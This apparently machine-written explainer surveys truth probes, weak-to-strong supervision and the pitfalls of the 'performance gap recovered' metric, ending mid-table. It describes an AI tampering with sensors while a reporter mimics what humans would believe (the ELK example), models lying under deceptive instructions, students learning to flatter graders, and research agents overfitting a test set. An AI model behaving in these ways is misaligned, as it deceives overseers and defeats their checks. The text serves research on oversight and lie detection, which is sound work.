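# Using a weak model's internal truth representations to supervise or improve a stronger model

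## Truth probes, weak supervisors and the ways to connect them

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement to predict whether the statement is true. AI safety researchers study these probes because people increasingly have to supervise models whose answers they cannot check. One proposal is to use the truth signal from a small, weak model to grade, train or steer a larger, stronger one.

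Developers shape the behaviour of language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training makes the highly rated behaviour more likely. This works only if the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human rater cannot tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant is answering questions about it honestly.

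Human supervision of stronger models is hard to test directly, because scoring the result requires answers that the supervisors lack. Burns and colleagues therefore replace the human with a weak model. They fine-tune a small model on correct labels and collect its predictions on new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tune a large model on those predictions, called weak labels. To get a ceiling, they separately fine-tune the large model on correct labels. The usual measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", the share of the gap between the small model's performance and the ceiling that the weakly trained large model closes.

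The hope is that the student, a large pretrained model, can beat its teacher because it already represents most of what the task needs, and the weak labels only have to draw this knowledge out. Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their stand-in differs from the real problem, and both suggest that the stand-in is easier. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, which could make a human supervisor's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. Today's models have also seen plenty of human-level answers in pretraining, whereas nobody has written down superhuman ones.

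### Activations and linear probes

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the vector for token i after layer j as h with the indices i and j. These vectors are called the model's activations, or hidden states. In *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), each vector had 2,048 numbers in a model with 3 billion parameters and 5,120 in a model with 14 billion.

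A ten-token statement in a 32-layer model yields 320 activation vectors, one for each token at each layer, so the experimenter has to choose which to use. Bao and colleagues take the final token, because each position in these models draws only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last can draw on the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, at an intermediate layer. Rathmayr and colleagues average over all the tokens of an answer.

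The linear probe itself goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe has weights of its own to learn, but it never alters the model it measures. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

score = w · h + b

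Training requires activations from statements with known labels. Logistic regression converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1, then adjusts w and b to reduce a loss that grows with the probability the probe assigns to the wrong label, usually with a penalty on large weights. The mean-difference method computes w directly by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones, so w = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

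The two methods can disagree. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and truth moves it by 1 along the direction (1, 0) while falsehood moves it by 1 the other way. The fame of the place in the sentence, which is unrelated to truth, moves the activation by 2 in either direction along (1, 1).

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
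| Uppsala is in Sweden (true) | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Tokyo is in Peru (false) | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Gaborone is in Norway (false) | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mean difference, (2, 0), points along the first axis. Logistic regression with a light penalty instead finds a direction close to (1, −1), because that direction separates the two true statements from the two false ones.

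Logistic regression sorts these four sentences better. But its direction, (1, −1), equals two steps of truth minus one step of fame, so adding it to an activation would make the statement "truer" and the place more obscure at once. The mean difference is the truth direction alone. Marks and Tegmark use a similar scenario to argue for mean differences when the aim is to find the direction along which the model represents truth. The two methods can differ less than they do here, because a heavier penalty turns the logistic direction towards the mean difference when the data are balanced and centred, as Alpman and Altun (2026) point out in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*.

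Most studies grade a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains it as the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table has four pairs of one true and one false statement. Along (1, 0), the true statement scores higher in three of them, all except Uppsala against Tokyo, so the AUROC is 0.75. Along (1, −1), it scores higher in all four, so the AUROC is 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks well but backwards, which can be fixed by changing its sign. AUROC depends only on order, so a user who needs a verdict has to find the threshold between "true" and "false" some other way.

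### Truth, belief and honesty

A truth probe might measure any of at least three things: whether a statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, or whether the model is being honest in saying it.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish the ground truth (T), a model's belief (B) and its statement (S). A model is inaccurate when B differs from T. It lies when S differs from B and it intends the listener to accept S. Ren and colleagues use "belief" as a working term for the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also use the word as shorthand, and concede that a probe may be tracking a related property, such as how coherent or likely a sentence is.

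Take a small model that has picked up the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. (The capital is Canberra.)

| Situation | Model's answer | True? | Represented as true? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks plainly | Sydney | No | Yes | Yes |
| The prompt gives the model a reason to deceive the user | Canberra | Yes | No | No |
| The user asks for a wrong answer, as a game | Canberra | Yes | No | Yes |

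No two of the last three columns agree, so a probe that tracks one perfectly will fail as a detector of the others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) includes a case similar to the game in the last row, with true and false statements placed after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user then expects falsehoods, the paper counts the true statements as lies.

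The three columns coincide on ordinary training data, which consist of short, plainly stated facts that the model knows. On these data they also coincide with other properties that have little to do with truth. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identify three: how likely the text is, whether it agrees with the character the model is playing, and whether it complies with the instructions. For each property, they built a test set in which it conflicts with truth. One item contains an instruction to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, followed by a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". In another, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13.

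Labels that record the instruction instead of the behaviour cause a similar confusion. Some lie detectors learn to tell prompts that demand honesty from prompts that demand deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often such a label matches actual lying, when both kinds of prompt are equally common:

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d is the rate at which the model lies under each instruction. If a model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 70% of the time when told to deceive, the result is ½ (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8. One label in five is then wrong about whether the model lied, and a probe that learns the labels perfectly will reproduce those errors.

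Weak models in particular may also fail to represent a statement as either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this with a third label, "neither", and keeps the dataset's labels separate from the model's.

These distinctions matter a good deal for supervision. Supervision requires true answers from the weak model, but a probe that reads its beliefs perfectly will still return "Sydney" if the model mistakenly believes it. The weak model's honesty therefore matters little. The strong model probably knows more than its supervisor, so its beliefs are useful, and the concern is that its statements may not match them.

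### The latent-knowledge problem

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study how to get at those beliefs in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A predictor that forecasts the footage correctly must in some sense represent the swap or the tampering, even though the footage does not show it.

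The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a second part that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal computation. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers on the simple cases and get the same loss, so training doesn't favour the translator. If the human labellers make mistakes, the simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces them.

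The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when a person couldn't notice the tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen behind a hacked camera. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) tested whether a probe reads the correct answer or what the model is about to output. They fine-tuned models to mark additions correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and wrongly when the name is Bob, who thinks the first digit of a sum should be one higher than it is. For Bob, "3 + 29 = 42" is true. A probe trained on Alice's examples may have learned to read either the correct answer or the upcoming output, since the two are the same for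 Alice, but they differ on Bob's examples. The hardest version trains the probe on Alice's easy sums, in which the shorter number has at most two digits, and tests it on Bob's hard ones, in which the shorter number has at least four. This mimics a supervisor who can reliably label only simple cases.

If a weak model replaces the human supervisor, the strong model, or a probe on it, may likewise learn to predict what the weak model would say. Whether this happens probably depends on the kind of mistakes the weak model makes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that networks tend to learn simple rules, so a strong model may not learn errors that no simple rule explains. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a simple rule can explain them. For example, if a grader rewards agreement with the user, the strong model may learn to agree with the user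 because that rule fits the grades well.

### How the signal gets across

Five methods can connect a weak model's truth representations to a strong model. They differ in what passes between the two models and how much access they require.

The simplest way to connect the two models is through weak labels. The weak model labels a set of examples, and the strong model trains on those labels, which are either true-or-false judgements or probabilities. Burns and colleagues take the labels from the weak model's predictions, though a truth probe on its activations could also supply them. This method requires the ability to change the strong model's weights, but not to inspect its internals.

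Alternatively, the weak model's labels can guide a probe on the strong model's activations, leaving the strong model unchanged. The labels then only help to locate a direction that the strong model already has. Some methods, such as contrast-consistent search, look for a truth direction without labels by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite scores. These methods don't determine which end of the direction means "true". Mallen and Belrose use a labelled set to decide, flipping the probe if its AUROC falls below 0.5. If a weak model supplied those labels, it would contribute only one bit of information.

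In the outside-reader arrangement, the strong model writes an answer, a smaller model reads it, and a probe on the smaller model's activations returns a score. Rathmayr and colleagues call the smaller model the observer. It reads source passages, a question and the finished answer in a single pass, and generates no text. Their probe estimates whether the answer contains anything the passages do not support, which is a narrower question than whether the answer is true. Because the method needs only the strong model's text, it works even when that model is available only through an interface. However, the probe has access only to the observer's representation of the text, not to the strong model's beliefs.

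A probe's direction can also be transferred from one model to another. Alpman and Altun run 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, fit a rotation that aligns the two sets of activations, and apply it to the probe's direction. The rotation is needed because the two models' activations may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the same position may represent different things. This step requires no truth labels, although training the original probe did. Alpman and Altun intend the method for a company that changes models after deleting its labelled texts, or that never had the right to keep them. If the company still has the texts, they recommend training a new probe on the new model.

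The last route, steering, also transfers a direction, but adds it to the strong model's activations as the model generates text. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to prepare the data, which is to pair each question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, then extract the vector from the contrast between the two sets. In the simplest version, the vector is again the mean difference, multiplied by a chosen strength and added at one layer. A vector from a small model needs the same translation as a mapped probe before a larger model can use it. It must also meet a stricter requirement than a probe, because a direction can separate true statements from false ones, as (1, −1) did in the toy example, and still change something besides truth when added to the activations.

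## Performance gap recovered and the reference points it needs

Burns and colleagues calculate the performance gap recovered, or PGR, from three scores on one test set:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model answers 70% of the test questions correctly, the student 76% and the ceiling 85%, then the student has recovered 6 of the 15 percentage points between the weak model and the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 6/15, or 40%.

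If the experimenter had chosen a bad learning rate for the ceiling model and it reached only 80%, PGR would be 6/10 = 0.60. The method would look 50% better, even though the student hadn't changed.

### The three training runs

Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half, keeping questions that share a premise in the same half. The weak model trains on the first half, then labels the second half with probabilities, and the student trains on those labels. Without the split, the weak model would label examples whose answers it had already seen, so its labels would be unrealistically accurate.

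The ceiling is a fresh copy of the strong model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) trains it on the same examples as the student, so the two runs differ only in their labels. The research group EleutherAI also sets aside a third batch of weak labels to decide when to stop training the student. For the student, only the final test uses correct labels.

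With the weak model at 70% and the ceiling at 85%, different students would score as follows.

| Student's accuracy | PGR | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.20 | The student is worse than its supervisor |
| 70% | 0 | The student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor |
| 85% | 1 | Weak labels worked as well as correct ones |
| 88% | 1.20 | The student beat the model trained on correct labels |

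A student that copies its supervisor, mistakes included, gets a PGR of 0. Fitting the training labels perfectly is therefore a failure here, which is unusual in machine learning. But a PGR of 0 doesn't prove that the student is a copy, since the student could have fixed some of the supervisor's mistakes and made an equal number of new ones.

PGR can exceed 1 because the ceiling comes from a training run, which can go badly even with correct labels. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would prefer them. On one dataset about harmless answers, the weak model agreed with the human judgements 70.02% of the time, the ceiling 72.54% and the student 73.11%, for a PGR of 1.23. Human preferences are also noisy, so some of the "correct" labels in such datasets are wrong.

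### Small gaps and averages

If the student in the first example had scored 77% instead of 76%, PGR would have been 0.47 instead of 0.40. With a weak model at 82%, a student at 83.2% and a ceiling at 85%, PGR is again 0.40, but one more point for the student raises it to 0.73, and one point less lowers it to 0.07. Errors of that size are ordinary, since a score near 76% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.35 points.

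The other two scores have errors as well. If all three have an independent standard error of σ, and g is the gap between the ceiling and the weak model, then to a first approximation

standard error of PGR ≈ (σ / g) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²)

For a PGR of 0.40 and a σ of one point, this comes to 0.08 when the gap is 15 points and 0.41 when it is 3 points. The true error is often somewhat smaller because the three models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, but it still grows without limit as the gap shrinks toward zero.

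Le and colleagues got an extreme PGR on a dataset of judgements about which of two answers is safer. Their weak model scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 88.79%. The student had gained 0.82 points on a gap of 0.08, so PGR was about 1,000%. The standard deviation of scores between training runs was more than 0.4 points, several times the gap. If the ceiling had been 87.87%, PGR would have been −820%. The study also reports PGRs of 1,537.5% and −1,315%. Le and colleagues warn readers about such values and report them only for comparison with earlier work.

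When the weak model beats the ceiling, the sign of the ratio is also meaningless. A weak model at 80%, a ceiling at 78% and a student at 77% give −3/−2 = 1.5, which would normally mean that the student beat the ceiling, although here it scored lowest of the three. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and prints a dash. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because all three models had an AUROC above 0.999. This is reasonable, but the average then covers only tasks with a visible gap.

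Averaging makes the problem harder to notice. Le and colleagues trained one pair of models on three datasets about helpful answers, with these results for plain training on weak labels:

| Dataset | Weak | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.74 | 72.68 | 79.23 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.50 | 71.31 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 76.97 | 76.56 | 77.43 | −89% |

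The average of the three PGRs is −1%, as if the students were about as good as their supervisors. If we average the scores first and then compute PGR, we get −72%. The second method weights each dataset by its gap, so HelpSteer3, with a gap of 3.49 points, counts 13 times as much as Anthropic Helpful, with a gap of 0.26. In the first method, a gain of 0.45 points on Anthropic Helpful cancels losses of 3.06 and 0.41 on the other two datasets. The two averages measure different things, and a paper that reports only one of them should also print the raw scores. Burns and colleagues use the median PGR across their language tasks, which is less sensitive to extreme values but ignores the size of the gaps.

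### The weak floor and the ceiling

A better supervisor usually produces a better student, but it also raises the score from which PGR is measured. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same strong model on science questions with two different supervisors. The ceiling was 93.4%. With a supervisor at 64.7%, the student reached 77.9%, a PGR of 46%. With a supervisor at 83.8%, the student reached 88.1%, a PGR of 45%. The second student made about half as many mistakes as the first, but its PGR was slightly lower.

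*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), which calls the supervisor's score the "weak floor", likewise found nothing meaningful in how PGR varied across weak models. PGR is better suited to comparing two training methods that use the same weak model, strong model and test set.

The floor must also be the accuracy of whatever produced the labels. Suppose a weak model answers 70% of questions correctly, a truth probe on its activations gets 75%, and the strong model's ceiling is 85%. If a student trained on the probe's labels reaches 76%, it has recovered one point of the ten-point gap between the probe and the ceiling, for a PGR of 0.10. Using the weak model's own accuracy as the floor would raise the PGR to 0.40, but five of the six points gained would come from the probe.

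Using several supervisors raises a similar problem. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) computes PGR against each weak model separately and reports the average. If the weak models score 60%, 70% and 79%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the average PGR is 0.42. But the student is only one point better than the best supervisor, and its PGR against that supervisor is 0.09.

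The ceiling is more problematic than the floor because it is supposed to represent everything the strong model could do. Burns and colleagues describe it roughly that way, but they measure how well one training procedure worked. If a better procedure could have brought the strong model to 95% in the first example, the student actually recovered 6/25 = 0.24 of the available improvement.

The ceiling can vary considerably with how the strong model is trained on correct labels. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues got an average of 72% from a linear probe trained on correct labels, and 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on them. Either number is a defensible ceiling for a study of probes. If the weak model scores 62% and the student 67%, the PGR is 0.50 with the first ceiling and 0.25 with the second. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) instead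 uses a strong model trained by reinforcement learning as the ceiling, and calls the metric "reasoning gap recovered". Its student learns by imitating the weak model's written reasoning, so the student and ceiling differ in training method as well as supervision.

Comparisons between strong models also depend on the reference points. In an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, a weak model with 56.6% accuracy supervised two strong ones. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The second is the better classifier, but its PGR is lower (41.5% against 58%) because its higher ceiling left a larger gap to recover.

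A method that improves the student may also raise the ceiling. Burns and colleagues gave their strong reward models extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels. This helped both the students and the models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues recomputed the ceiling with the extra training included. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 70%, and a method lifts the student from 76% to 79% and the ceiling from 85% to 88%. PGR is then 0.60 against the old ceiling and 0.50 against the new one, and 0.50 is the fair figure for judging the weak labels.

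When a student is tested on a dataset it was not trained on, the ceiling can be a strong model trained on correct labels from either the test dataset or the student's own training dataset. Le and colleagues measured both. Plain students trailed the model trained on the test dataset by 6.37 points on average, and the model trained on correct labels from the student's training dataset trailed it by 5.22 points. The change of dataset therefore accounted for 5.22 points of the students' gap, and the weak labels accounted for the other 1.15.

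### Chance and the test set

An accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would achieve. If 70% of the statements in a test were true, a "weak model" that always answered "true" would match the one in the first example, yet its labels would contain no information about individual statements. Burns and colleagues balance their language datasets so that guessing gives 50%. EleutherAI avoids this problem by computing PGR from AUROC instead of accuracy. The two kinds of PGR are not directly comparable, because AUROC does not depend on the model's classification threshold.

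The test set must not inform any decision made during training, including when to stop. Stopping time matters because students often improve at first and then get worse as they learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried stopping when accuracy on correct labels was highest, which they call cheating. On the language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. A legitimate alternative is to stop when the student best matches a held-out set of weak labels, but PGR was still 10 points higher with the cheating method.

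Trying many methods on one test set leaks information more slowly. If a researcher tests 20 equally good variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than it is. That adds about 0.12 to PGR when the gap is 15 points, and about 0.6 when the gap is 3. Burns and colleagues admit that they checked against correct labels many times while developing their methods, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language datasets. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues allowed AI agents unlimited scored submissions, which they acknowledge effectively turned the test set into a validation set.

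### Prompting the strong model

None of the three scores in the formula measures how well the strong model performs before training on the weak model's labels. Suppose the strong model in the first example scores 78% when simply prompted with the questions. The student's 76% still gives a PGR of 0.40, even though the training has made the strong model worse. If the prompted score were 74%, the training would have added two points, and prompting alone would have produced the other four points of the student's lead over the weak model.

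Burns and colleagues found that some strong models did worse on chess puzzles after training by much weaker supervisors than when they were only prompted. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so they started from a high level. On many of seven language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels, which suggests that what these models knew was not very hard to elicit.

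On other tasks, prompting achieves much less. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports that Llama 2 70B, prompted without examples, did far worse on two sets of mathematics problems than after training with weak supervision. The weak model seems to have contributed something on these problems, if only by providing examples of how to work through them.

Any study that reports PGR should also report the prompted score, ideally from a carefully refined prompt. A bad prompt makes the method look better than it is, as does a badly trained ceiling. Using correct labels to choose the best prompt makes the method look worse than it is, because the baseline then receives information that the student never had. Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting benefits more than fine-tuning when tasks resemble the pretraining data. If so, prompting may be a less useful baseline for abilities that nobody has written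 about.

Methods other than prompting can also reach a high PGR while learning little from the weak model. A probe found by contrast-consistent search, for example, may need the weak model only to determine its sign. Lang and colleagues train the strong model on its own answers wherever a classifier predicts that it can answer correctly, and on weak labels elsewhere. They train the classifier on correct labels from other datasets. With the weaker of their two supervisors, this raised PGR on the science questions from 46% to 65%, but the weak labels alone don't account for the improvement. A method can also exploit shortcuts in the data without relying on either model, as when Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most common answer to a maths problem was often the correct one.

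None of these is necessarily a bad way to get true answers from a strong model, but they become a problem when someone cites the PGR as evidence that weak supervision works. A simple check would be to replace the weak labels with random ones, keep everything else the same, and see how far the student's score falls.

### Tasks without correct labels

People want weak supervision for tasks where nobody has the correct answers. Without those answers, nobody can train the ceiling model or measure the accuracy of the student or the weak model, so all three scores in the formula are missing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and justify their own use of correct labels as a scientific convenience.

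What we can measure without labels is how often the student disagrees with its supervisor. For true-or-false questions, one of the two must be right whenever they disagree, so

student − weak = d × (2q − 1)

where d is the share of questions on which they disagree, and q is the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. If they disagree on 20% of questions and the student is right in 65% of those cases, the student is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 points better, as in the first example. If it is right in only 35% of them, it is 6 points worse. The rate of disagreement is the same in both cases.

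This helps a little, because someone with a limited budget for expert checking can spend all of it on the disagreements. It doesn't require knowing the weak model's accuracy. But it gives only the numerator of PGR, and fails if the experts can't settle the disagreements either.

Researchers can use PGR to compare methods on tasks with known answers, then use the best one on tasks without them. This works only if the results carry over. Researchers can test whether results carry over from one task with known answers to another, changing one thing at a time.

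Changing only the supervisor can reverse which of two training methods has the higher PGR. Lang and colleagues compared plain training on weak labels with a variant that rewards the student for being confident, using yes-or-no questions about short passages. With a GPT-2 supervisor, plain training had a PGR of 4% and the variant had −11%, meaning its student did worse than the supervisor. With a better supervisor and the same strong model and questions, plain training had a PGR of 18% and the variant had 33%.

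Weak-to-strong training that works on one dataset can fail on another. Jeon and colleagues trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and used it to label photographs that had been degraded in 19 ways, including blurring. Plain weak-to-strong training had worked on ordinary photographs, but the student ended up worse than its supervisor for 11 of the 19 kinds of damage. In the reward models of Le and colleagues, the training run with a PGR of 1,537.5% gained 1.23 points on its own dataset but lost 0.39 points relative to the weak model on another dataset about harmlessness. Scale also matters. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was within the noise.

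Given these results, I think the reply is about half right, if the checkable tasks are varied enough. A method that repeatedly fails on them is probably not worth trying on anything harder, so PGR is useful for ruling methods out. If a method beats the alternatives with many supervisors and many kinds of data, we can have some confidence in it. But we can't predict its PGR on a task where people can't judge the answers, because moving to such a task changes the supervisor, the data and usually the scale at once. EleutherAI concludes from its uneven results that developers would still have to verify how a particular model had generalised, using a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

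### Other yardsticks

The simplest alternative is the raw gain, which is the student's score minus the weak model's. It requires no ceiling and doesn't become huge when the gap is small, so the PGR of about 1,000% becomes a gain of 0.82 points. Le and colleagues also compute the gain on datasets the student didn't train on, and subtract any loss on the dataset it did train on. One method they tested gained 9.95 points on a new dataset but lost 15.67 on the one it trained on, for a net score of −5.72. The disadvantage of raw gains is that a two-point gain means something different at 70% than at 97%.

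*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) compares the student with a strong model trained directly on the few correct labels used to train the weak model. Its "outperforming ratio" is the directly trained model's excess error divided by the student's, where excess error is the amount above the lowest achievable error. Suppose the best possible accuracy is 90%, the directly trained model gets 74% and the student gets 76%. Their excess errors are 16 and 14 points, so the ratio is 16/14, or about 1.14. A ratio above 1 favours the student. If it is below 1, the user would have done better to train the strong model directly, which can happen even when the student's PGR is respectable.

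When researchers move a probe from one model to another, there is no student. The natural comparison is with a native probe, i.e. one trained with correct labels on the new model itself. Alpman and Altun report how much of the native probe's advantage over guessing survives the move:

share kept = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

This ratio has the same form as PGR, with chance as the floor and the native probe as the ceiling. The gap between them is usually large, so the ratio is fairly stable, but the low floor also raises the scores. In the first example, the student would score 26/35 = 74%, and the weak model itself would already score 57%.

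The share of performance recovered also depends on the choice of ceiling. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Alpman and Altun's transferred mean-difference probe has an AUROC of 0.82. This recovers 86% of the above-chance performance of a native mean-difference probe, but 74% if the ceiling is a native logistic probe, which performs better on the model it was trained on. They also average probes from several models and report how much of the remaining gap to the native probe this closes. An improvement of 0.004 on an easy task closes 61% of the gap, while an improvement of 0.018 on TruthfulQA closes 44%. These percentages exclude models on which a single transferred probe already beats the native one.

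*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) avoids ratios and reports the AUROC points lost. The native probe still helps diagnose failures. In that study, every probe transferred to one small Llama model performed near chance on TruthfulQA. The native probe worked well, which showed that the model had a usable truth signal and the transfer had failed. Without the native probe, a reader might conclude that the model had no such signal.

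Alpman and Altun also measure how many correct labels a transferred probe is worth. They train native probes on more and more labelled examples until one matches the transferred probe. The results look very different from the share kept, although the two columns below cover slightly different sets of model pairs.

| Task | Share of native advantage kept | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or safe request (XSTest) | 99% | 4 or fewer |
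| Harmful or benign request (hh-rlhf) | 99.5% | 19 |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 86% | 21 |
| Hard or easy maths problem (MATH-500) | 95% | 57 |

The XSTest probe loses almost no performance when transferred, but a native probe can learn the same task from a handful of examples, so the transfer saves almost no labeling. The TruthfulQA probe loses much more, yet a native probe needs about five times as many labels to match it as to match the XSTest probe. This label count also depends on correct labels, which the experimenter needs to train and test the native probes. It is the easiest of these numbers for a user to act on. Someone who can get 30 TruthfulQA answers checked would probably do better to train a new probe than to transfer an old one.

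## How well small models represent truth

A small model's activations can help supervise a larger model only if a probe trained on them can separate true statements from false ones outside its training data. Nearly every probe does well on new examples from its training topic, so the informative tests keep the probe fixed and change the wording, topic, task or instructions.

### Scale and negation

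In 2023, Marks and Tegmark compared three Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" through each model and plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13B model separated true from false, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, so a probe trained on one set would label the other backwards. Only the 70B model separated both kinds of statement in the same direction.

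Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe may pick up a feature that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. One candidate is how closely two words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are just as closely associated in the false statement "Paris is not in France" as in the true statement "Paris is in France". Text likelihood has the same problem. For statements about which country a city is in, the probability that the 70B model gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85, but for negated versions the correlation was −0.63. Testing a probe on negated statements is therefore an easy way to check whether it tracks truth or just plausible text.

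In 2025, Bao and colleagues compared eight Llama models by training probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and testing the probes on the same statements with "not" added.

| Model | Topics on which probes beat chance on negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
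| Llama-3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

Model size only partly explains the results, since the newer 8B models did as well as the older 13B ones. Bao and colleagues also set a low threshold for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level.

A probe can fail on negation even in a model that handles it well, if the probe reads too early a layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. The problem went away in the middle layers. Accuracy on the training topic doesn't reveal this failure, so whoever chooses the layer also needs some labelled negations.

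Larger models also do better in tests of answer selection. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a mean-difference direction from 50 labelled questions and used it to choose among four answers to school science questions from the ARC-Challenge test. Accuracy rose from 44.7% in a 1B Llama model to 59.0% in an 8B one, and from 61.1% in a 1.5B Qwen model to 80.0% in a 7B one. The 1.5B Qwen model was therefore more accurate than the 8B Llama model. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reports a similar trend for a detector without a trained probe, whose accuracy rose from 70.3% in Gemma-2 2B to 78.4% in Gemma-2 9B. Some of these gains probably come from larger models knowing more answers rather than having a cleaner truth direction.

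### New tasks and instructions

To judge a statement made of two others joined by "and" or "or", a model must judge both parts and combine the results. Probes that Bao and colleagues trained on single statements in Llama-3.1 8B beat chance on both kinds of combination, though they were weaker on "or" for three topics. Small models' outputs can be much less accurate on "or" than on "and". In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked chat models to label statements "True" or "False". The 8B Llama chat model got 97% of simple affirmative statements right and 93% of those with "and", but only 53% of those with "or". The 70B version got 90% of the "or" statements right.

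Bao and colleagues also applied their statement probes to answers to trivia questions, which is close to what a supervisor would have to do. They sampled 20 answers per question from Llama-3.1 8B, of which 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of the accepted ones were correct. It therefore kept 93% of the correct answers but removed only 35% of the wrong ones. Filtering improved the answers noticeably, but more than a third of those left for training a stronger model would still be wrong.

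In smaller models, transfer depends heavily on the task. Armstrong and colleagues applied the direction from their science questions to other tests in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer that the model considers most probable:

| Test | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
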